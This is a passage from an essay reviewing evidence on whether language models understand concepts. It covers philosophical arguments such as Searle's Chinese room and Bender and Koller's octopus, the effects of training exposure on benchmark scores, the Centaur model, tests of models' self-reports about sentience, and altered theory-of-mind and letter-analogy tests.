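Two more experiments had the models check their own work. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query which it was. The average rate of disagreement, on the same doubled scale, was 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In the second, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and then marked the answers. Claude, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers.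 It correctly answered that they were third cousins but did not accept that answer when marking it. The average rate in this experiment was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also mark its own wrong answers as correct.

One objection they consider is that a definition alone may be too weak a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times. They simulated keystones that also required several correct judgements of examples, and found only modest gains. But their standard was demanding. A model counted as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

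The other objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Scores from people on the same tasks would have been a much better reply, because the argument depends on models' errors being unlike human ones. Some of the items asked models to spot psychological biases in posts from an online advice forum. A person who can define the sunk cost fallacy correctly might still disagree with the experts about some of those posts.

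The "lower bound" is also doubtful because it doesn't separate competence from performance. It counts careless marking and disagreements over ambiguous questions as misunderstandings of the concept, but people who understand family relationships can still lose track of cousins.

All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates describe an earlier generation. Two of the reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, very rarely disagreed with their own examples (0.03 and 0.04), although their rates on the exam-based experiment were 0.66 and 0.50. The later success of reasoning models on De Haan and colleagues' new stories suggests that the gap between knowing about a concept and using it has narrowed, at least for false beliefs. Better scores don't refute the formal point, however, because a test can miss rare mistakes as easily as common ones.

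### From faculties to understanding

Even if a model really has the faculties and uses them to answer, some philosophers would still deny that it understands. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The best-known sceptical argument is much older than today's models.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and sends back answers that a native speaker might have written, without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it works with the form of symbols (syntax) and has no access to their meaning (semantics).

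A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, rulebook included, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply don't accept that the man can tell whether the system he is running understands Chinese, because he reports only on his own understanding.

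Functionalists, Searle's main opponents here, hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, whether it is in a brain or a computer. The belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state is normally caused by rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads someone to pick up an umbrella. If a model's faculties are connected to one another in the right way, a functionalist has no reason to deny that it understands, and premise 3 is true.

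Functionalism does not hold that behaviour alone is enough. Block's machine behaves perfectly, but it contains only rows in a table and no states that play the part of a belief or a wish. A functionalist can therefore accept premise 3 and still refuse to credit a model with understanding on the strength of its score, because the model may have achieved that score without any such states. Searle's objection is different. He supposes from the start that the room gives excellent answers, so no score could count against his argument.

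### Words and the world

A second doubt is whether a system trained only on text can connect words to the things they refer to. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It can't see the islands, but it learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to use some sticks in self-defence. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

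Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller made a prediction that scores could contradict. They wrote that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Their example was an octopus that learns English by intercepting messages and can't advise someone facing a bear. A model trained on the internet has read a great deal about bears, so good advice from it might show that text carries more meaning than they thought, or only that the test wasn't sensitive enough. Many recent models also train on images, which puts them outside the original claim.

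Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, challenges the assumption behind this kind of criticism, that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental imagery. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. He then considers the most likely defeaters. One is the theory that all concepts are partly made up of sensory experience. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and one exception is enough to refute the general claim. He responds in the same way to theories that thought depends on the body, on action or on the surrounding world.

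He accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or perhaps the idea of space. Language would help a good deal. A being that reads about Barack Obama can think about him, much as people think about historical figures they have only read about, because the name connects the reader to the man through other speakers. But the being would still only partly grasp colour.

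Chalmers claims only to have rebutted one argument. He doesn't argue that language models think, and he describes pure thinkers as conscious, so the possibility of pure thinkers doesn't directly support the idea of understanding without consciousness. His account of pure thinkers' limits fits some of the test results. Working out who knows what in a false-belief story takes mostly abstract concepts, but the story of Adu's flower, which Claude got wrong, also takes a grasp of space.

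### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They began with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to extracts on Daily Nous, they then appealed to fairness, arguing that machines should be judged as people judge one another, by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They wrote that current models exceed the standard people apply to one another.

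They treat intelligence as a functional property, which commits them to something close to premise 3, and they answer several objections on that basis. In their view, a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. An intelligent system needn't set its own goals, and they cite the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as answering only when someone asked. Slow learning doesn't matter either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

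Maudlin uses the example of the fruit to answer the appeal to fairness. People don't look inside one another's heads partly because they already know roughly what's there. Marcus objects that the comment confuses performance on tasks with intelligence and redefines AGI to suit its conclusion. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question itself is the bigger problem.

The most thorough of these replies is *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026), by Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas. Feser argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence", and too broad in any case. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite is yellow too. Likewise, a definition of intelligence that a mere simulation would satisfy can't prove that a machine is intelligent.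 Feser identifies intelligence with forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to another.

Feser then argues that people already know that AI only simulates intelligence, because its methods can do nothing else. He compares it to a stage magician's show, which the audience knows isn't real magic, however impressive it is, because the magician uses sleight of hand. Using Searle's terms, he holds that algorithms respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning, so more data can only make the simulation more convincing.

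Feser's criticism of the definition is good, but his argument from methods is weaker. Developers design the training procedure, but they don't write the steps the trained model uses to reach an answer. *Against LLM Reductionism* points out that a model's training task does not settle how the model works. Neurons also respond to physical signals, so the argument seems to rule out human understanding unless something more than physics is at work in people. Feser can accept that, since he believes the human intellect is immaterial, but most functionalists can't. He also treats a program's failures as revealing that it lacks understanding, but doesn't count any of its successes as evidence that it understands.

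### Real and simulated commitments

Even a model that thinks about the world might not be making claims about it. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau observes that a model can refer to the right things and still produce falsehoods, and proposes looking at assertion and accountability instead of reference. This returns to Brandom's view that a speaker who makes a claim takes on responsibility for it. Philosophers who share that view disagree about whether language models can take on such responsibility.

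Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that language models conform to the rules of good inference without following them. A child who copies an adult's chess moves conforms to the rules of chess, but she isn't following them if she has no idea that a move could be illegal. In his view, models likewise give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when asked, without anyone having taken on a commitment. He calls the results simulations of assertion.

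Sambrotta rejects two compromises. The first is that a model speaks for somebody else, as a press officer does. He objects that in most conversations with a chatbot, it is hard to identify anyone who takes responsibility for what it says. The second is that models are like small children beginning to learn the rules. He replies that adults correct a child as someone who must answer for what she said, whereas training adjusts a model to reproduce statistical patterns. He acknowledges that training with human feedback involves correction, but thinks it is the wrong kind.

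Others who draw on Brandom, such as Arai and Tsugawa, are more generous. Sambrotta himself cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) for the proposal that a system could be sapient without being sentient. Pete Wolfendale takes the middle position described in the title of Belshaw's account of his view, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*.

A tester can at least look for the behaviour that goes with commitment. Muhammad tried this by confronting one system with a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The system remained coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it didn't clearly withdraw what it had said. A trial of one system is weak evidence, and a better result wouldn't have persuaded Sambrotta, who holds that no output can establish understanding by itself. On Brandom's account, commitments also depend on how members of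 a community treat one another. Whether a model has commitments may therefore depend partly on what people are willing to hold it to, and a test of the model alone couldn't measure that.

### Where evidence about training comes in

Evidence about training bears on premise 2, the claim that the model has no other route to the answers. If the model was trained on the test items, or on many others of the same type, it may have had another route, and its score is weaker evidence of the faculty. If it does equally well on problems for which it had no such training, the other route becomes a less likely explanation.

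The same evidence can't settle premise 3. Searle's argument applies to any program, whatever its history. Feser expects more training to produce only a better imitation, while Chen and colleagues would credit a system with intelligence no matter how long it took to learn. Sambrotta does appeal to how models are trained, but his opponents also know this and disagree with him about whether a system trained that way could understand anything. A complete list of its training data wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

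## How training on similar material raises a score

Exposure is any earlier training on material that resembles a test, and it comes in three degrees. A model may have trained on the same type of task, such as stories in which one person doesn't know what another has done. It may have trained on the same template with different details, such as the Sally-Anne story retold with Tom, Priya and a set of keys. Or it may have trained on the test's own items, which is called contamination. Training on a task type or template breaks no rule, and developers often do it on purpose, but it can raise a score by more than it improves the ability the test targets.

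### From the textbook to the test

Text about classic psychology tests usually includes the answers. Lecture notes, revision websites and research papers retell the Sally-Anne story with other names and objects, so pre-training data contains many versions of it.

Training rewards a correct prediction however the model arrives at it. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 stories in which someone puts an object down, goes away and comes back to look for it. In 980 of them another character moves the object in secret, and in the other 20 the owner sees the move through a window. A model that keeps track of what the owner believes will predict all 1,000 endings. A model that always names the first hiding place will predict 980 with a much simpler rule, so only the other 20 stories push the model towards tracking beliefs.

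Developers add practice problems in post-training, and a program can turn one word problem into thousands by changing the names and numbers. Some developers also mix questions and answers into the pre-training text. Others choose their pre-training text partly by checking which mixture produces the best scores on well-known benchmarks, which prepares a model for those tests even if nobody writes practice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call all these practices "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

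Checks for leaked items do not catch practice on similar tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Three of the 12 groups of benchmark items came from versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The training tasks gave practice in the same kind of work, so they could pass the check and still prepare a model well for the test.

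### Giving every model the same practice

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot simply look up how much practice a model has had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got round this by giving every model more of it. They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had not yet gone through post-training, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of four-option questions that test general knowledge. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention these practices at about that time. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

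A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pre-training, and r is the score that guessing would give. The value c is the point where more computing power starts to lift scores above guessing, and α is how steeply they then rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models that used the same computing power. The lead was just over 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

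The researchers then trained every model on the same material before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. After this training, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. Older models improved far more, including some that had previously scored no better than guessing, which suggests that the newer models had already trained on plenty of similar material.

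Models trained with more computing power still did better after the practice, so it had not erased all the earlier differences between models. The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead. They copied the older models and gave only the copies some practice, which created a similar lead over the originals. The lead disappeared when the researchers then trained originals and copies alike.

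Changing the format of the questions showed that training had made newer models better at multiple-choice tests, but they did not necessarily know more than older models. ARC Challenge (school questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally hide the options from the model and count the one it rates as the most probable continuation as its answer. Newer models had no significant lead on these tests in that format. They had a large lead when the researchers displayed the options with letters and asked for one of them, as MMLU does. When the researchers hid the options on MMLU, the newer models no longer led. Leaked questions would probably have helped in both formats, so they are unlikely to be the main explanation.

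The mathematics result means something different. A student who does better at mathematics after working through 600,000 problems has learned some mathematics, not merely the format of an exam. The older models' ability to catch up shows that the newer ones had no special aptitude for the subject, but it doesn't show that their answers lacked real skill. The correction that removes a trick of format from the other result therefore removes a real, if ordinary, skill from this one.

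In both cases, training on similar material distorts comparisons between models. After all the models were given equal training of this kind, they moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and one moved by 21. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia model families, but after equal training all three improved with computing power at much the same rate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. Giving every model the same training is expensive, however, and many tasks don't have enough suitable training material.

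All 56 models date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent work also finds that format matters. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) follows a model through training and records when it can first give a fact in each of several formats. The paper reports that the model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps and at multiple choice after 99,000, but at a negated form of multiple choice only after 868,000. Facts that the model could already give in one format often failed to appear in another by the time the researchers expected them, so a tester who used a single format would have misjudged what the model knew. In sentence completion, only 32% appeared by then, compared with 72% in multiple choice.

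### A model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is a useful case for seeing what training on psychology experiments achieves because its developers, unlike most, set out to do it. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe the model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each record gives the instructions, then every choice a participant made and what happened next. The training adjusted the model only on the choices, so that it would learn to predict what the person did.

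The score is −ln p, where p is the probability Centaur gives to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. On participants whose records the researchers had withheld from training, the average score was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialist models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialist models on all but one of the experiments compared.

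Predicting the choices of new participants in a familiar experiment is an easy test, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments less and less like its training data. In one training experiment, people choose spaceships to look for treasure on other planets. Centaur also predicted choices well in a version that kept the same structure but used magic carpets. It did well on a game with three options, although the games of that type in its training data had either two or more than three. The researchers had left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data, but Centaur still predicted people's answers to questions based on a law school admission test better than Llama did. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports similar success on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions, which makes this a more thorough check of how far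 training carries over than most benchmarks get.

Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* described Centaur to the public in terms that go well beyond prediction. Critics soon tested whether Centaur needed to understand an experiment to predict people's choices in it. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialist models. Centaur might have worked out the missing information from the rest of the record, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further.

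Liu and Ding made three altered versions of each of the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. One version removed the instructions, another replaced them with an order always to answer "J", and the third kept only the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two of the four in the third. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. One such cue might be a participant's tendency to repeat the last choice or to switch.

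The false instruction to answer "J" is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices rather than follow the instructions, so if the record shows the person pressing other keys as well, a good predictor should expect more of the same. The record also shows how many points each choice earned, which reveals much of the task. The version with only the choices is stronger evidence, because Centaur could still beat models designed for the task without any description of it. Centaur did best with the original text, though, so it was making some use of the instructions and the record. Together, these results suggest that good predictions on these tasks can come largely from habits in people's choices, and so are poor evidence that the predictor understands what people are choosing between.

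*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to the whole approach because Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data. Centaur has at least picked up regularities specific to people. In one study, it predicted human responses 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35%. However, although Centaur was trained on the results of memory experiments, critics quoted by Science (2025) point out that it can recall far more digits than a person. They also point out that it can respond with superhuman speed.

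### Statements about a model's own mind

Questions about a model's inner life are especially prone to this problem, because human writing is full of first-person accounts of pain, doubt, boredom and joy. A model can learn from them how a conscious speaker talks without being conscious. Post-training then teaches it how its developers want it to talk about itself. So whether a model claims or denies having feelings, it could have learned that answer in training.

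Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers about sentience were truthful. They put about 50 questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", to open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models said that humans were conscious but that they were not. The researchers then trained programs to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it treated a statement as true. They used questions with known answers and told the models to answer some of them falsely, so that the programs would learn to distinguish what a model treated as true from what it said. When applied to the questions about sentience, the programs showed no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

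Earlier work by Berg and colleagues suggests the opposite. As Kaiser and Enderby describe it, GPT, Claude and Gemini models often reported experiences when told to focus on their own focus, and suppressing internal features linked to deception or role-play made a Llama model more likely to make such claims. Kaiser and Enderby treat their own result as evidence against sentience in the models they tested. But a model trained on many statements that language models are not conscious could represent that claim as true, just as it represents the location of Istanbul. Researchers can use its internal activity to distinguish a lie from a belief, but not to tell whether the belief came from introspection or from the training text.

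A better approach is to test what a model does with knowledge of itself. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" and borrows a method from research on animals. In his Delegate Game, the model tries to help its team get as many hard questions right as possible, either by answering a question itself or by passing it to a teammate. A model that can tell when it is unsure should give its teammate the questions it would get wrong.

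Exposure can provide a shortcut here too, because a model may have learned from human writing which subjects people find hard, and pass on those questions without using any measure of its own confidence. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for topic, question length and other visible signs of difficulty. After this adjustment, the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having got it right earlier was weak. It never rose above 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, for any model on any of the four question sets. For models that provide the probabilities behind their answers, the correlation between choosing to answer and confidence measured from those probabilities reached almost 0.5. Newer models tended to do better, up to the newest he tested, from August 2025.

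Ackerman's Second Chance Game tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and requires a different one. The model has no record of the earlier answer, so it must work out what it would have said. Because models often change their answers for no good reason, Ackerman compared this with a version that tells the model only that its answer was lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, though the effect was modest. Neither game asks the model to describe its mind, so fluent talk about inner life doesn't raise its score.

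### Whether a learned skill is still a skill

An obvious objection is that people also learn by exposure, and nearly all their abilities depend on practice. A medical student learns to read X-rays by looking at thousands of them, and nobody concludes that she isn't really reading them.

People who retake an intelligence test usually score somewhat higher the second time, particularly if the questions are the same. Psychologists call this a practice effect and don't conclude that the person has become more intelligent. The test's scoring tables come mostly from people who were new to it, so a score after practice doesn't mean quite the same thing. Testers may therefore wait before a retest or use a different version.

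*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that psychologists who study animals have to consider an animal's previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus before they can interpret its success. A child taking the Sally-Anne test has probably never heard the story, whereas a language model has been trained on many versions of it along with the explanation. Comparing their scores therefore overstates the model's ability, even if it has learned something real.

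One group of researchers traced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to the documents that had influenced them in a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens. For factual questions, each answer drew mostly on its own set of documents, which often contained the answer. For three kinds of simple mathematics problem, the same documents tended to influence many questions of the same kind. These documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate steps, but they often demonstrated a method, as a formula or as computer code. This supports the objection, since picking up a method from worked examples is much of what people mean by learning. The problems were simple, though, and a model can apply a learned method to a case it doesn't fit, as Claude did when it used the usual method for false-belief stories and overlooked that Adu could see the top of the chest.

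Some exposure clearly produces a general skill. *Procedural Pretraining* describes models that began their training on meaningless but orderly sequences, such as strings of correctly paired brackets. On a test of finding one piece of information in a long text, accuracy rose from 10% to 98%. Brackets share no topic or wording with such a text, so a habit tied to the test's format can't explain the gain. The models seem to have learned to keep track of items over a distance.

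Varied training material can raise a model's score on questions about similar material. According to Search Engine Journal, researchers trained small models on biographies of fictional people and then asked about facts in them. Models that could reproduce the text often couldn't answer the questions. When the researchers added varied versions of some people's biographies, accuracy on questions about the other people, whose biographies stayed the same, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The models had learned how to extract facts from biographies, even those they had seen in only one form, but the skill carried over only to sufficiently similar material.

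Exposure is more likely to produce a skill when the examples vary in everything except the ability they require. If they also share a wording, a layout or a usual answer, the model can rely on that instead, as the model in the invented example did with the first hiding place. The multiple-choice practice helped newer models on any subject, but only when the options were shown, so what they gained was a general test-taking skill, which is a poor sign of knowledge. How widely an improvement applies therefore matters more than how the model acquired it. A model that has learned to reason about beliefs from thousands of familiar stories should still answer correctly when the wording is strange and the usual answer is wrong.

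## What happens when classic psychology tests are altered

A tester can check whether a model has learned an ability or only a familiar answer by changing a well-known test so that the familiar answer is wrong. In the story of Sam and the opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", the familiar answer is that she believes the bag contains chocolate. If the tester makes the bag transparent, Sam can see the popcorn and has no reason to trust the label.

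### How an altered test works

The tester changes the detail that a memorised answer depends on, but not the ability the test is meant to measure. A solver that works out what Sam believes from what she can see and read can answer both versions of her story, whereas simpler methods work for only one.

| Method | Opaque bag | Clear bag |
|---|---|---|
| Name what is on the label | Right | Wrong |
| Name what is in the bag | Wrong | Right |
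| Work out what Sam believes | Right | Right |

Sam's belief about the clear bag is true, so a solver that treats every belief as true would still get that version right. A model therefore has to pass both versions before its answers count as evidence that it can track beliefs.

People need to take both versions too. The tester may be wrong about the right answer, as Ying and colleagues found with many published answer keys, or the altered version may simply be harder. The figure to look at is the model's drop minus the human drop,

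D = (M₁ − M₂) − (H₁ − H₂),

where M₁ and M₂ are the model's scores on the original and altered versions, and H₁ and H₂ are people's scores. If a model falls from 90% to 40% while people fall from 95% to 85%, D is 40 points. A large D means that the change hurt the model much more than it hurt people, but the tester still has to find out why.

### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's eight changes

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models newly written versions of two standard tasks, the mislabelled container and the Sally-Anne plot. The published study covers 11 models. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Kosinski argued that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests don't measure it in people.

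Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected that choice because a test that is sound for people may not be sound for a machine that answers by another method. He changed two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each and gave them to GPT-3.5, the best performer in Kosinski's first round of tests. In the original popcorn story, the model gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the completion of a sentence about what Sam believes. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. The model gave a 98% probability to "basket" as the place where John thinks the cat is. It still preferred the familiar answer after all eight changes.

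| Change to the story | Right answer | Probability of the familiar, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes it | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The new place | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | The new place | 97% |
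| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | The new place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The new place | 99% |

The question about Mark is the most revealing because it adds no new objects or physics, and Mark obviously knows where he put the cat. Ullman suggests the model may have followed the usual pattern of these stories, in which someone looks for the object in the wrong place.

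These results rest on one model, with one story for each change and no human scores. They also depended on the wording of the question. When the model was told that Sam is delighted to have found the clear bag and had to complete a sentence about what she loves eating, it preferred popcorn to chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported the opposite. He later traced the error to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which made the model prefer chocolate. A solver who understood the story would not change its answer because of an extra space, but a result this sensitive also needs many more trials.

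Ullman argues that failures of this kind should count for more than successes. A machine that answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly and fails on 213 × 261 scores over 99%, but it probably hasn't learned to multiply. He is right if the machine always fails at long multiplication, but a single failure might be a slip, which people who can multiply also make. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested the clear-container change on a larger set of stories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8% right. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the models chose the familiar answer far more often than chance.

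### Which step the models missed

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step where the models went wrong. In one of their 14 stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the question is what she loves eating. The researchers added one clue at a time and asked each question 20 times.

| Version of the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
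|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |

GPT-4 did no better when the prompt emphasised that the container was transparent, but it did much better when the prompt said that Anna recognised the contents. The version in which she recognised the words on the label shows that the improvement didn't come just from the extra sentence. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could do more than match patterns, but failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

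This explanation only partly excuses the model's errors, because working out what people know from what they can see is itself part of theory of mind. Ullman points out that young children can do it. When the story includes the fact that Anna recognises the ice cream, there is little left to work out about her mind, yet GPT-3.5 was still right only 54% of the time.

### People take the altered tests

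Ullman had assumed that his changes would not trouble people, and Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Their main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 250 people on five kinds of task: false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and stories about misdirection and similar behaviour. The people and all three models answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly, including those about new stories that the researchers had written with the same logic.

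In a separate control study, the researchers used changes like Ullman's. The GPT models again did badly, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the changes. Hu and colleagues add that the models still did significantly worse than the people. The gap was therefore smaller than it looked when human success was assumed.

Altering a test can also show that a low score understated a model's ability. In a faux pas story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, and the researchers marked this wrong. When they asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. It had made the inference but answered the original question too cautiously. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original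 question, to which the right answer was always "no", but further variations suggested that it simply tended to say that characters didn't know things.

### Reasoning models on false-belief stories

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not reasoning models. The closest repeat with newer models is by de Haan and colleagues, who wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles in case developers had trained models on the published versions. Reasoning models solved most of the new stories, so the failures Ullman reported in 2023 have largely gone. One remaining failure was Claude's mistake about the flower on top of the chest, which came from changing "in" to "on", as in Ullman's story about the cat on the basket.

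De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the right solution rather than acquired a new form of reasoning about minds. They base this partly on earlier work suggesting that reasoning training mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach some of the time. On that interpretation, GPT-4 scored 20% on the clear container because it could already solve the problem but seldom did.

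Reasoning doesn't help on every theory-of-mind test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three existing benchmarks. On the hardest, which has deceptive characters and up to four levels of belief about belief, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.55, against 0.69 for its ordinary counterpart, although OpenAI's o3 scored 0.75 against GPT-4o's 0.61. With more reasoning effort, o3's score fell from 0.84 to 0.69. DeepSeek R1 also improved markedly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. They take this as evidence that it had been matching its answers to the options instead of working them out.

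Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning harms performance on hard social problems, but their token limit may also explain some of the errors. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. DeepSeek R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so it may sometimes have reached the limit before giving an answer. When they stopped a small Qwen model after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score rose from 0.48 to 0.71, which fits both explanations.

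The scores on these benchmarks show that solving Ullman-style stories doesn't guarantee success with more complicated ones. They can't show whether models were relying on familiar answers, because the benchmarks weren't altered versions of a familiar test. *OSCToM* (2026), which describes a way to generate harder stories, also treats tracking beliefs in adversarial or socially complex settings as an unsolved problem.

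### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

Researchers have had a similar argument about analogy puzzles. In one, "abcd" changes to "abce", and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way. Most people answer "ijkm", moving the last letter one place along the alphabet. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained on the task.

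Critics changed the alphabet in these puzzles because it is so familiar. Damian Hodel and Jevin West did so first, in *Response* (2023), with a randomly shuffled alphabet and larger gaps between letters. In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. If "e" and "m" trade places, for example, "abcd" changes to "abcm" because "m" now follows "d". By the same rule, "ijkl" should change to "ijke", because "e" now follows "l". A solver who relies on the ordinary alphabet will still answer "ijkm".

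Lewis and Mitchell gave the puzzles to 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest puzzles, averaged across alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with unfamiliar ones, especially those made of symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles. When a puzzle had three complications, such as doubled letters and reversed order, people got 26% right and GPT-4 20%, and the alphabet made little difference to either.

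Their digit puzzles give a cleaner comparison. Each puzzle is a grid of numbers that follows a pattern, with one cell blank. In the original version, the blank is always at the bottom right.

| Version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 81% |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Blank in a random position | 77% | 48% |

Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so GPT-4 wasn't relying on familiar numbers. Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points and raised people's by nearly 6, so the difference between the two changes (D) is about 39 points. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine trials of a separate check, so it hadn't misread the grid. It may do better when the blank comes last because the missing number is then the next piece of text, which is what pre-training teaches it to predict.

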